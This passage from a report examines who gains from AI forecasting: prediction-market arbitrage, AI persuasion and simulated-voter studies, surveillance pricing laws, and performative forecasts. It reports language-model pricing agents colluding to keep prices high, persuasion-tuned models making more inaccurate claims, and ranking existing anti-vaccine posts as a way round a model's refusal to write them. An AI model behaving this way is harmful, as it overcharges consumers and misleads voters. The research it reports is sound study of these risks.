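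Kalshi said in May 2026 that trading by institutions had grown by 800% in six months, to nine times its earlier level, according to ABC Color's *La 'app' de predicciones Kalshi, valorada en 22.000 millones* (2026). The company announced this along with a new round of investment, so it had an incentive to choose a flattering number. It didn't say how many of these institutions used AI.

### Forty million dollars without a forecast

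Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, a much-cited estimate of automated profits. Arbitrage means profiting from inconsistent prices. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a tower is approved costs 45 cents, and one that pays $1 if it isn't costs 50 cents. Anyone who buys both pays 95 cents and is certain to get $1 back.

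The most successful account made about $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made about $8.2 million. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the biggest accounts as behaving like bots. Trades like these require only arithmetic and speed, with no knowledge of the subject being bet on.

A language model could be more useful for spotting links between differently worded markets, such as one on who will win an election and another on the winning margin. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to find such pairs. Across 13 pairs about the 2024 American election, they detected less than $100,000 of profit, so almost none of the $40 million came from trading on these links.

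The total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to the same twelve months and found $291,424. Saguillo and colleagues grouped everything an account had bought within about an hour. That could include a trader who bought "yes" at 40 cents, saw its price rise to 50, and then bought "no" at 50 cents. The trader locked in 10 cents but took a risk in between, since the price could have fallen. Gebele and colleagues counted only trades with a clear way of securing the profit, which meant buying a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or buying a suitable set and exchanging it through a Polymarket tool within about ten seconds.

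Gebele and colleagues also left out bets on both sides of a single question, which made up over $10 million of the earlier $40 million total. Polymarket treats an offer to buy "yes" at 45 cents as an offer to sell "no" at 55, so the two sets of prices should always match. In a week of data from May 2026, they found only 20 mismatches in over 300 million messages, which they attributed to technical glitches. Their stricter count may miss some genuine arbitrage, but it suggests that the $40 million is closer to a broad estimate of profits from clever trading than a measure of risk-free profit.

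Competition has also reduced the profit on each trade. The median gain from using Polymarket's exchange tool was about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents in the following year and a half, and 8 cents by early 2026.

### The people on the other side of the bet

Few users win on prediction markets. The Wall Street Journal analysed 1.6 million Polymarket accounts and found that 0.1% of them had taken 67% of the profits, according to Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*. Those accounts, fewer than 2,000, made nearly half a billion dollars. Kalshi said that it had 2.9 losing users for every winning one over a recent month. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) says users lose because most of them end up betting against professionals. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026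 American midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

Optimisers with AI appear to be beating the public on prediction markets, but better forecasting may have little to do with it. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *أسواق التنبؤ تبتلع أموال المتداولين... والروبوتات تحقق مكاسب كبيرة* describes a Bloomberg analysis of Polymarket trades since the start of 2025. The busiest accounts, which are probably automated, averaged 89 trades a day and made $131 million in total. Everybody else averaged about two trades a day and together lost about the same amount. The busy accounts made money by trading earlier and at better prices, not by predicting outcomes better.

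Ordinary users were often right but still lost money. If you pay 90 cents each for contracts that pay $1 and win 85% of the time, you will usually be right but lose an average of 5 cents per contract. A better forecast would help only if it led you not to buy at that price.

Using AI doesn't guarantee a profit. John Pederson, a former restaurant cook, made $41,000 on Kalshi, partly with a sports strategy he developed with AI. He then bet all of it that a celebrity would say a particular word on television, and lost. A trading firm with the same AI would normally have limited the size of a single bet.

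The public does get some benefit from these markets. Mint mentions US Federal Reserve research that found Kalshi useful for forecasting economic trends.

### Governments

Mantic has also worked for the British government. The Straits Times mentions this in passing, without naming a department or a decision that the forecasts informed. The mention is evidence that a government was among the early customers, but not that the forecasts changed any policy. Officials have often bought forecasts without acting on them.

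British public bodies are certainly buying more AI in general. Piggott (2026), in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, counts contracts whose title or description contains words related to AI:

| Year | Contracts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 220 | £124 million |
| 2023 | 258 | £424 million |
| 2024 | 338 | £582 million |
| 2025 | 520 | £1.18 billion |
| 2026, to October | 554 | £1.54 billion |

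Elsewhere the tracker gives the 2026 total as £1.59 billion. The government's autumn budget added £50 million for AI in the civil service and £35 million for GovAI, a body meant to help departments develop and buy AI. The public sector doubled its yearly number of AI contracts between 2023 and 2025.

But hardly any of this can be matched to one of the three uses. The tracker comes from Tussell, a company that sells data to government suppliers, and sorts contracts into themes such as computing, data management and staff training. None of the themes is forecasting or strategy. The tracker lists Blackpool Council among the biggest buyers, with £300 million, and the construction company Hochtief among the biggest suppliers, with the same amount, so at least one "AI contract" may be largely a building project.

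The largest contract since 2018 is for an older kind of forecasting. In 2021 the Met Office, Britain's weather service, agreed to pay Microsoft £1 billion for a supercomputer. Weather forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day, and nearly everyone wants them to be accurate. The British public has shown that it will pay a great deal for forecasts under those conditions, even if hedge funds haven't done so first.

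A count of contracts would also miss cheap use. A council officer could ask an AI system a hundred questions at $8 each, or put them to a chatbot that the council already pays for, without anyone signing a contract that mentions AI. So the tracker can't show that councils have failed to adopt forecasting. By contrast, 30% of the hedge funds in Sheng and colleagues' survey sample said they didn't use generative AI for investing, which is evidence of non-adoption.

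### AI forecasts of American democracy

The clearest case of AI forecasting for a public audience comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor the state of American democracy and regularly survey experts and the public. Its July 2026 report, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, found that experts still had serious concerns but thought democracy had recovered somewhat from the low points of Donald Trump's second term. The report came amid attempts to redraw congressional districts for partisan advantage, claims of widespread election fraud and Supreme Court rulings on voting rights.

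Alongside the report, the group published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public web page with forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch and each system's reasoning. For comparison, it shows the Metaculus community's forecasts and, for six main events, the experts' forecasts. It also includes a version of the experts' forecasts that Bright Line Watch has adjusted for their tendency to be too pessimistic. Forecasts stay on the page after the outcome is known, so readers can still see the ones that were wrong.

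The page doesn't compare people and machines fairly, because their forecasts date from different times. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could respond until 27 July and had up to six weeks more news. The Metaculus figures date from 11 August. Bright Line Watch states these dates clearly, but a reader who compares only the percentages could easily mistake the benefit of answering later for foresight.

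For a deliberating public, the reasoning may be more useful than the numbers. If a reader thinks a system has misunderstood how a court works, they can say so and others can judge the objection, which they couldn't do if the page gave only a probability of 30%. The page also reverses the usual order of adoption, at least for these questions, because a citizen can read the same companies' forecasts as a hedge fund for free. But the public will have adopted the forecasts only if people read them before deciding how to vote, what to report or which threat to prepare for.

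### Comparing like with like

The figures for finance and government differ partly because financial activity is better documented. American investment companies have to disclose their holdings, and Polymarket trades are all recorded on a public ledger. An editor who asks an AI which story will matter next month leaves no such record, and neither does a charity that uses one to plan for a famine. Political campaigns also have a reason to keep their forecasts private, since their opponents would like to know which districts those forecasts favour.

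None of the surveys of fund managers covers political campaigns, legislatures, regulators, newsrooms, charities or citizens' assemblies, and a count of British public contracts doesn't measure adoption by most of them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the premise, that hedge funds adopted AI for investment analysis quickly and the best-equipped ones profited. Mutual funds used it too but gained much less from it, so "optimising actors" is too broad a description of who gained. Finding out whether a party's campaign office adopted forecasting before its members in parliament did would require a different comparison. Asking both which of their decisions in the past three months, if any, an AI forecast changed would be more useful than asking whether they use AI, since nearly everyone may soon say yes to that.

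## When the public is what is being forecast

A town council and a developer can both use a weather forecast without taking anything from each other. But if the developer can forecast the lowest price the council would accept for a piece of riverfront land, it can offer only that amount and keep whatever extra the council might have got. The claim that optimisers gain by predicting the public depends on forecasts like the second, which are about the people on the other side of a deal.

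### What a seller gains from knowing its buyers

Suppose a bottle of nasal spray costs $4 to make, and three customers would pay at most $20, $14 and $8 for one. A shop that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at $14, where it sells two bottles. If it could predict each customer's limit, it could charge each a different price. A customer's gain is their limit minus what they pay.

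| What the shop knows | Prices | Shop's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the general pattern | $14, $14, no sale | $20 | $6 | $26 |
| Each limit, to within $2 | $18, $12, $6 on average | $24 | $6 | $30 |
| Each limit exactly | $20, $14, $8 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

In the middle row, the shop's predictions can be up to $2 too high or too low, with every error equally likely. The shop does best by charging $2 less than it predicts, because losing a sale would cost it more than the discount does. These rough predictions let the third customer afford the spray, and the customers are no worse off as a group, although the keenest one loses $4 and the other two gain $2 each. Making the predictions perfect moves the last $6 from the customers to the shop without creating any new value.

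All this assumes that the customers can't buy elsewhere. If a shop across the road sells the same spray for $6, it doesn't matter that the first shop knows somebody would pay $20. Predicting people is most profitable for a seller with few rivals or whose customers can't easily compare prices.

Voters and campaigns don't bargain over a price, so it is harder to say what a voter loses when a campaign predicts them well. A voter who hears the argument most likely to win them over may have heard a good argument. The voter loses if the campaign picked the argument because it works and the voter would have rejected it with more time or better information.

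### Testing messages on simulated voters

A campaign choosing between ten adverts would traditionally show each one to a few hundred people and compare their survey answers with those of people who saw none. It can now describe imaginary voters to a language model, such as a 58-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and ask how each would answer after seeing each advert or none. An advert's predicted effect is the difference between the average answers with and without it.

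The best evidence that this works is Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026). They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4, now an old model, simulate the answers. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even in studies unpublished when its training data ended, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. On a separate set of 15 very large experiments, the correlations were lower but still matched those of pooled expert forecasts.

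GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A campaign can still use such predictions to choose between adverts, since doubling every effect leaves their order unchanged, but they could seriously mislead it about whether the best advert is worth paying for. Bickley also points out that people could get around some safeguards, because a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts may still rank existing ones by how many people they would put off vaccination.

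Simulated voters are much worse at replacing an ordinary opinion poll. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers gave each person in three real surveys a "digital twin", a copy of the model Claude Opus 4.6 that had that person's profile and answered on their behalf. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose.

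The twins did badly on current events. Real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the twins' figure was 46% both times, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). Repeating Pew's October result of 40% would have been more accurate. The twins also overstated agreement within groups. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 95% of twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of the people they represented.

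The survey company Verasight also got mixed results. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight and Pew both conduct surveys of real people, so neither is a neutral judge. But the pattern makes sense, because models are trained on far more text about questions that pollsters ask every week.

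The same method can be good at predicting experiments and bad at predicting polls, partly because an error can cancel out when you subtract one result from another. Suppose an advert raises support from 40% to 43% among real voters, and from 52% to 58% among simulated ones. The simulation overstates the level of support by at least 12 points, but it is right that the advert helps, and it may still rank the advert correctly against others.

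A campaign also can't judge its simulated voters by how realistic they look. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers made the predicted effects less accurate. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) simulated an experiment in which people judged news headlines. The model could predict whether an effect existed and in which direction, but couldn't reliably predict its size or how much it varied between groups. A campaign that wants a different advert for every group needs both of those estimates.

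More information about each person may help. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes earlier work in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Few voters will give a campaign a two-hour interview, but a company with years of someone's messages or purchases may already have comparable information.

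### What the persuasion experiments found

A campaign can also have an AI talk to voters directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's agreement by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who had no such conversation. For two of the models, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

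Models were hardly more persuasive when they knew about the individual. Giving them people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics as well, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. So the AI's advantage comes mostly from how much it can say, as the later contest with elite debaters also suggested, and much less from predicting each listener.

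Prediction did help when it was used to choose replies. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need much money to copy the method.

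Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the models' claims accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were judged accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An AI tuned for persuasion in every way the researchers tested would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. They may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

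Listeners are unlikely to catch false claims. In the debating contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The effects also fade. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the debating contest and a related study, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations close to polling day or keep repeating them.

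In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A short chat with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, although it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. For a party whose supporters often don't vote, mobilising them could be more useful than converting opponents, but signing a petition takes far less effort than voting.

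### From paid volunteers to real voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AIs argue for leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They report larger effects than researchers usually find for video adverts. Scientific American describes the American result as a shift of a couple of points on a 100-point scale, while PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* gives nearly four. Both figures are well below the effects in the British issue experiments, probably because people had firmer views about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than about most policies.

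None of this shows that a campaign could move an election by the same amount. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Those in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. The experiments also did not include follow-up messages from an opposing campaign. A two-point shift on a scale of agreement does not mean a two-point shift in the vote, because most people who soften slightly towards a candidate will still vote as they had planned.

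The main obstacle to persuading voters with chatbots is getting them to talk, since few will spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a party's chatbot without being paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tried to include the cost of reaching voters, and estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per voter persuaded, against $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But the estimate comes from a simulation, and ordinary methods were much easier to expand. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some comparisons between chatbots and campaign adverts take the adverts' effects from older experiments instead of testing both side by side.

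### Prices that follow the customer

Shops have a much easier time than campaigns because the customer has already come to them. Regulators use the term "surveillance pricing" for a seller's use of personal data to charge people different prices. The National Law Review's *When Your Data Sets Your Price* (2025) cites a newspaper report that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, charged people different prices for the same items from the same shops. When New York City's council voted on a ban in November 2026, it pointed to an investigation that had found price differences of up to 23% on a grocery platform. Another investigation had found a television whose price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer pulled into the shop's car park. Wilkins reports both examples in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

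These cases show that prices vary between people, but they don't show that sellers can predict what each person would pay. The council described the grocery prices as experiments, and a company that is still experimenting may not know its customers' price limits very well. The television is closer to the spray example. Somebody who has already driven to the shop is less likely to go elsewhere, and a seller can tell they are there from their phone's location alone.

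Sellers can also predict each other. Suppose two shops sell the same spray to 100 customers a week between them, and each bottle costs the shops $4. At a price of $10, they split the customers and make $300 each. If one cuts its price to $8, it gets all 100 customers and makes $400 that week. Once the other shop matches the cut, they make $200 each. Compared with staying at $10, the first shop to cut gains $100 in the first week and loses $100 in every week after the other responds. If both shops expect a quick response, neither will cut its price, and the customers together keep paying $200 a week more than they would at $8.

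Language models seem to collude without help. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models setting prices in simulated markets with a few sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. Small changes to harmless-looking phrases in their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models selling several products divided the market between them. Older pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high, but according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. A language model can start immediately from written instructions.

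But these markets are all simulated and much simpler than real retail markets. The simulations show what such programs can do but don't measure how much anyone has overpaid because of them.

### Where the law stands

American states and cities have moved quickly on pricing. The main rules, most of them from The National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, are these:

| Place | What the rule does | In force |
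|---|---|---|
| New York State | Makes sellers disclose when an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set the price | November 2025 |
| California | Bans pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, if sellers use them as part of an illegal agreement or force them on others | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans software that uses landlords' non-public data to recommend rents | January 2026 |
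| Maryland | Stops large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge an individual more for food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services, with exceptions | July 2027 |
| New York City | Bans surveillance pricing and restricts personalised discounts | A year after the bill becomes law |

New York City's council passed its bill by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, and the mayor supports it. New York State's legislature passed a similar ban in June, but it had not reached the governor by early September. Courts may also narrow some of the rules. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, is challenging a New York State law on rent algorithms as a violation of free speech. The state agreed not to enforce the law against RealPage or its customers until a court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Mondaq's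 *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*.

The European Union introduced a milder rule earlier. Since 2022, its Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. As in New York State, customers learn that the shop has predicted something about them, but not what price other customers would have been offered.

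Earlier American cases mostly concerned rival companies that shared an algorithm. As Mondaq's *The Price Isn't Right* explains, a company can break the newer laws on its own, using only its own data. Those laws cover a shop that estimates the most each customer will pay. But neither the earlier cases nor the newer laws clearly cover two shops whose language models independently avoid a price war, because the shops have made no agreement and need not know anything about their customers.

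### A rule every two years, a new tactic every month

Firms also forecast the rules themselves, like the American company that buys regulatory scenarios from Mantic. Suppose a legislature needs two years to revise a rule on pricing, and a shop needs a month to change its software:

| Month | Legislature | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bans prices based on browsing history | Starts rewriting its software |
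| 1 | | Uses customers' location instead |
| 24 | Extends the ban to location | Starts rewriting again |
| 25 | | Uses the battery level of customers' phones |

The rule stops the shop from predicting its customers for only one month in 24, or about 4% of the time. A perfect forecast of the next rule would let the shop prepare its new software in advance and avoid losing that month. This is only a small gain, because the shop already adapts faster than the legislature.

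Forecasts are worth more to slower companies. A chain that needs a year to replace its pricing system would lose 12 months in every 24 without warning, but none if it could reliably predict each rule a year ahead. But it often gets that warning for free. Connecticut's governor, for example, signed the state's retail ban in June 2026, and it applies from July 2027. A company would do better to spend its money on forecasts of bills that have not yet passed. Those forecasts could also help it identify which votes are close enough to be worth lobbying over.

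The usual reply is that the public can set a general rule instead of matching each move. A ban on using any personal data to set prices would have covered browsing history, location and battery level from the start. New York City's bill comes close to such a ban, and it also deals with a less obvious way around one. A shop could list the spray at $20, then send one customer a $6 voucher and another a $12 voucher. Customers would then pay $20, $14 or $8, as if the shop had set three prices. Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) explains that under the bill a shop must offer such discounts to anyone who meets its published conditions, and may use only a few permitted types of personal data to decide who qualifies.

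General rules are harder to write than this suggests. An earlier version of Maryland's law would have stopped food shops from using personal data to raise prices for an individual or a group of consumers. The final version covers only individuals, which may let shops charge a small group more. California's legislature did not define what it means to "coerce" another company into using a price, so the courts will have to decide. Connecticut, on the other hand, revised its consumer pricing rules several times in 2026 alone, so lawmaking need not take two years.

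A general rule still has to be enforced, but it may not have to be enforced quickly. New York City could fine a shop up to $1,000 per violation. In the spray example, predicting every customer's limit exactly raises the shop's profit by $10 across three customers, or about $3.33 each. If every personalised price counts as a violation, the maximum fine outweighs the extra profit as long as the city catches more than one violation in 300. Violations are hard to catch, though, because each customer sees only one price.

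### Predicting the predictors

Customers, tenants and voters can use forecasting systems too. If the three spray customers knew the shop would sell for anything over $4 and could hold out for that price, they would keep nearly all of the $30. Nobody will spend $8 on a forecast to save a few dollars on a nasal spray, but a tenant who pays $2,000 a month in rent might buy one. If the forecast showed the landlord would accept 3% less to avoid an empty flat, the tenant could save $720 a year.

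The landlord still has some advantages. Connecticut banned the kind of rent-setting software landlords use because it draws on non-public data about other landlords' rents and empty flats, which tenants can't see. A landlord with 500 flats can also use one system for all of them and learn from every negotiation, while most tenants negotiate once every year or two. A tenants' union could pool its members' rents and offers in the same way, and split the cost of the forecasts among them.

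Voters can already go to Bright Line Watch's public page to read AI forecasts about American democracy, many of which depend on what politicians will do. Hundreds of millions of people also use chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that some of their conversations are about politics. This is evidence that voters consult AI, but not that they ask it for forecasts, such as whether a party will keep its promise. A correct prediction is also less useful to a voter than to a campaign, because a campaign that learns what will move 10,000 people can use it on all of them, while a voter who learns that a party will break its promise can change only their own vote.

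Voters who organise have more to gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded opponents. But equal access may not give either side control. If both sides in a referendum rely on the same few models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

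## Published forecasts that change or invite gaming

A town that wants its residents to debate a flood forecast has to publish it, while a property developer can keep its own private. People may react to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong, and anyone who would profit from a different number has a reason to tamper with it. If tampering is easy, optimisers can gain by gaming the forecasts the public relies on.

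A published forecast is reflexive if it changes the outcome it describes. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the event more likely, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely, as when a prediction of a traffic jam leads drivers to take another road.

Suppose a town has a 60% chance of flooding this winter if nobody prepares. The higher the published forecast, the more drains residents clear and the more sandbags they stack. Publishing a probability *p* changes the true risk to

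risk = 0.6 − 0.4*p*

If the town publishes 60%, the risk falls to 36%. If it then corrects the forecast to 36%, residents relax and the risk goes up again:

| Published forecast | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 36% | 45.6% |
| 45.6% | 41.8% |
| 41.8% | 43.3% |
| 42.9% | 42.9% |

Only one forecast comes true. Setting *p* equal to 0.6 − 0.4*p* gives *p* = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

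The developer has an easier job because its private forecast of 60% is correct as long as nobody publishes a forecast. If the town publishes 60%, a developer that knows how residents react knows that the true risk has fallen to 36%, and it can buy riverside houses cheaply from owners who believe the published number. The town would remove that advantage by publishing 43%.

### When a forecast can allow for its own effect

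In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon and the economists Grunberg and Modigliani examined, in separate papers, whether a forecast like the 43% always exists. Simon was writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani's paper was *The Predictability of Social Events*. Both papers showed that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In the town's case, the true risk can't be lower than a published 0% or higher than a published 100%. As the published number rises from 0% to 100%, the true risk therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If the true risk changes without a jump, the two must be equal at some point.

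If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose the council puts up a barrier whenever the forecast risk is 50% or more, which cuts the actual risk from 60% to 20%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low, and every forecast of 50% or more is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

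Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this requires knowing how people will react, including how much they believe the forecast. If the town's residents reacted half as strongly, the risk would be 0.6 − 0.2*p*, and the correct forecast would be 50%.

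Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging about cases where many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. These people revise their expectations after each mistake, and a forecaster can publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe it. Where everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, the forecaster's credibility matters most. A trusted forecaster can make a prediction that comes true only because it was published.

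### Systems that change what they learn from

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to machine learning. A company trains a model on past data and uses its predictions to make decisions, which change what people do, so the old data no longer describe their behaviour. Companies usually respond by retraining the model on new data, which changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a model.

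The flood table is a small example of retraining. Its forecasts settle because raising the forecast by one point lowers the risk by only 0.4 points. If the risk fell by more than one point, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods that keep learning as new data arrive also reach stable predictions.

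Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning system can handle even sudden jumps, without knowing in advance how people react, if it can choose between forecasts at random. In the barrier example, the town could publish just under 50% in three winters out of four and exactly 50% in the fourth. The town would then flood in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of winters. Anyone checking the record would find the forecasts accurate on average, although the true risk in any given winter was either 60% or 20%.

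This method also needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples. An online platform can get those from its users in a day, but a town has only one flood season a year.

### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

An accurate forecast may not do the most good. In the flood example, publishing 100% would cut the risk to 20%, less than half the risk under the accurate forecast. But the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.8, and residents would soon stop believing the forecaster, so the reduction in risk might not last beyond the first winter.

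Perdomo gives a more extreme case, which can be illustrated with a shaky bank. Suppose that publishing any chance of failure up to 50% makes the true chance one point higher, and publishing anything above 50% makes it one point lower. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average, but with a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get here. Publishing 0% leaves the bank with a 1% chance of failing, while publishing 100% gives it a 99% chance. Both forecasts score 0.01, so the forecaster gets the same score for saving the bank as for ruining it.

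*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that methods for finding stable predictions can settle on the least accurate ones available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, where a model gets better at predicting what people do, and steering, where its predictions push people towards doing what it predicted. They also review a measure of how far a platform can steer its users. A shopping site can do both when it predicts what you will buy and puts it at the top of the page. This gives a large platform an advantage over a town even if their forecasts are equally good, because the platform decides what its users see.

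### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts can affect voters in opposite ways. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, defines the "bandwagon effect" as a shift towards the party that is ahead and the "underdog effect" as a shift towards the one behind. A forecast may also persuade people that their vote won't matter.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested this last possibility with a game. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them on teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's predicted share of the vote and its probability of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when that probability was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9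 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the predicted vote share had no detectable effect.

Their other experiment, with 4,151 people, suggests why. By their calculations, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. But about 93% of people in each group said they would vote.

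Critics doubted that this is good evidence about real elections. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2020). In his own study of 854 people, Oleg Urminsky found that forecasts had no significant effect on voting intentions. He added that forecasts mislead people least in close races, where a few lost votes matter most. One of the game's designers replied that people give up nothing by saying they will vote, and that an effect is hard to detect when nearly everyone says yes. Gelman thought Urminsky's data were too noisy to settle the matter and didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

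*Swaying the Public?*, by Yang, Cai and colleagues, offers some evidence in the other direction. The researchers showed 1,327 people real forecasts of the 2022 elections for state governors. The forecasts slightly increased people's intention to take part, although this study didn't measure actual voting either. The strongest real-world result that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls came out. But exit polls leave almost no doubt about the result, unlike a forecast of 70%.

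A campaign can use private forecasts to decide where to send canvassers without making its own supporters complacent, and it can publish only the forecasts that help it.

### Moving the published number

The simplest way to game a prediction market is to buy contracts until the price moves, then wait for people to quote the new price. Politicians have long bet on themselves in the hope of looking more likely to win. It is hard to tell from past cases whether this works, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

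Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved that problem with a large field experiment on Manifold, a site whose users could turn their winnings into donations to charity. They took 817 markets and, at random, raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. They then tracked the gap between the raised and lowered prices:

| Time since the bets | Gap, percentage points |
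|---|---|
| None | About 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

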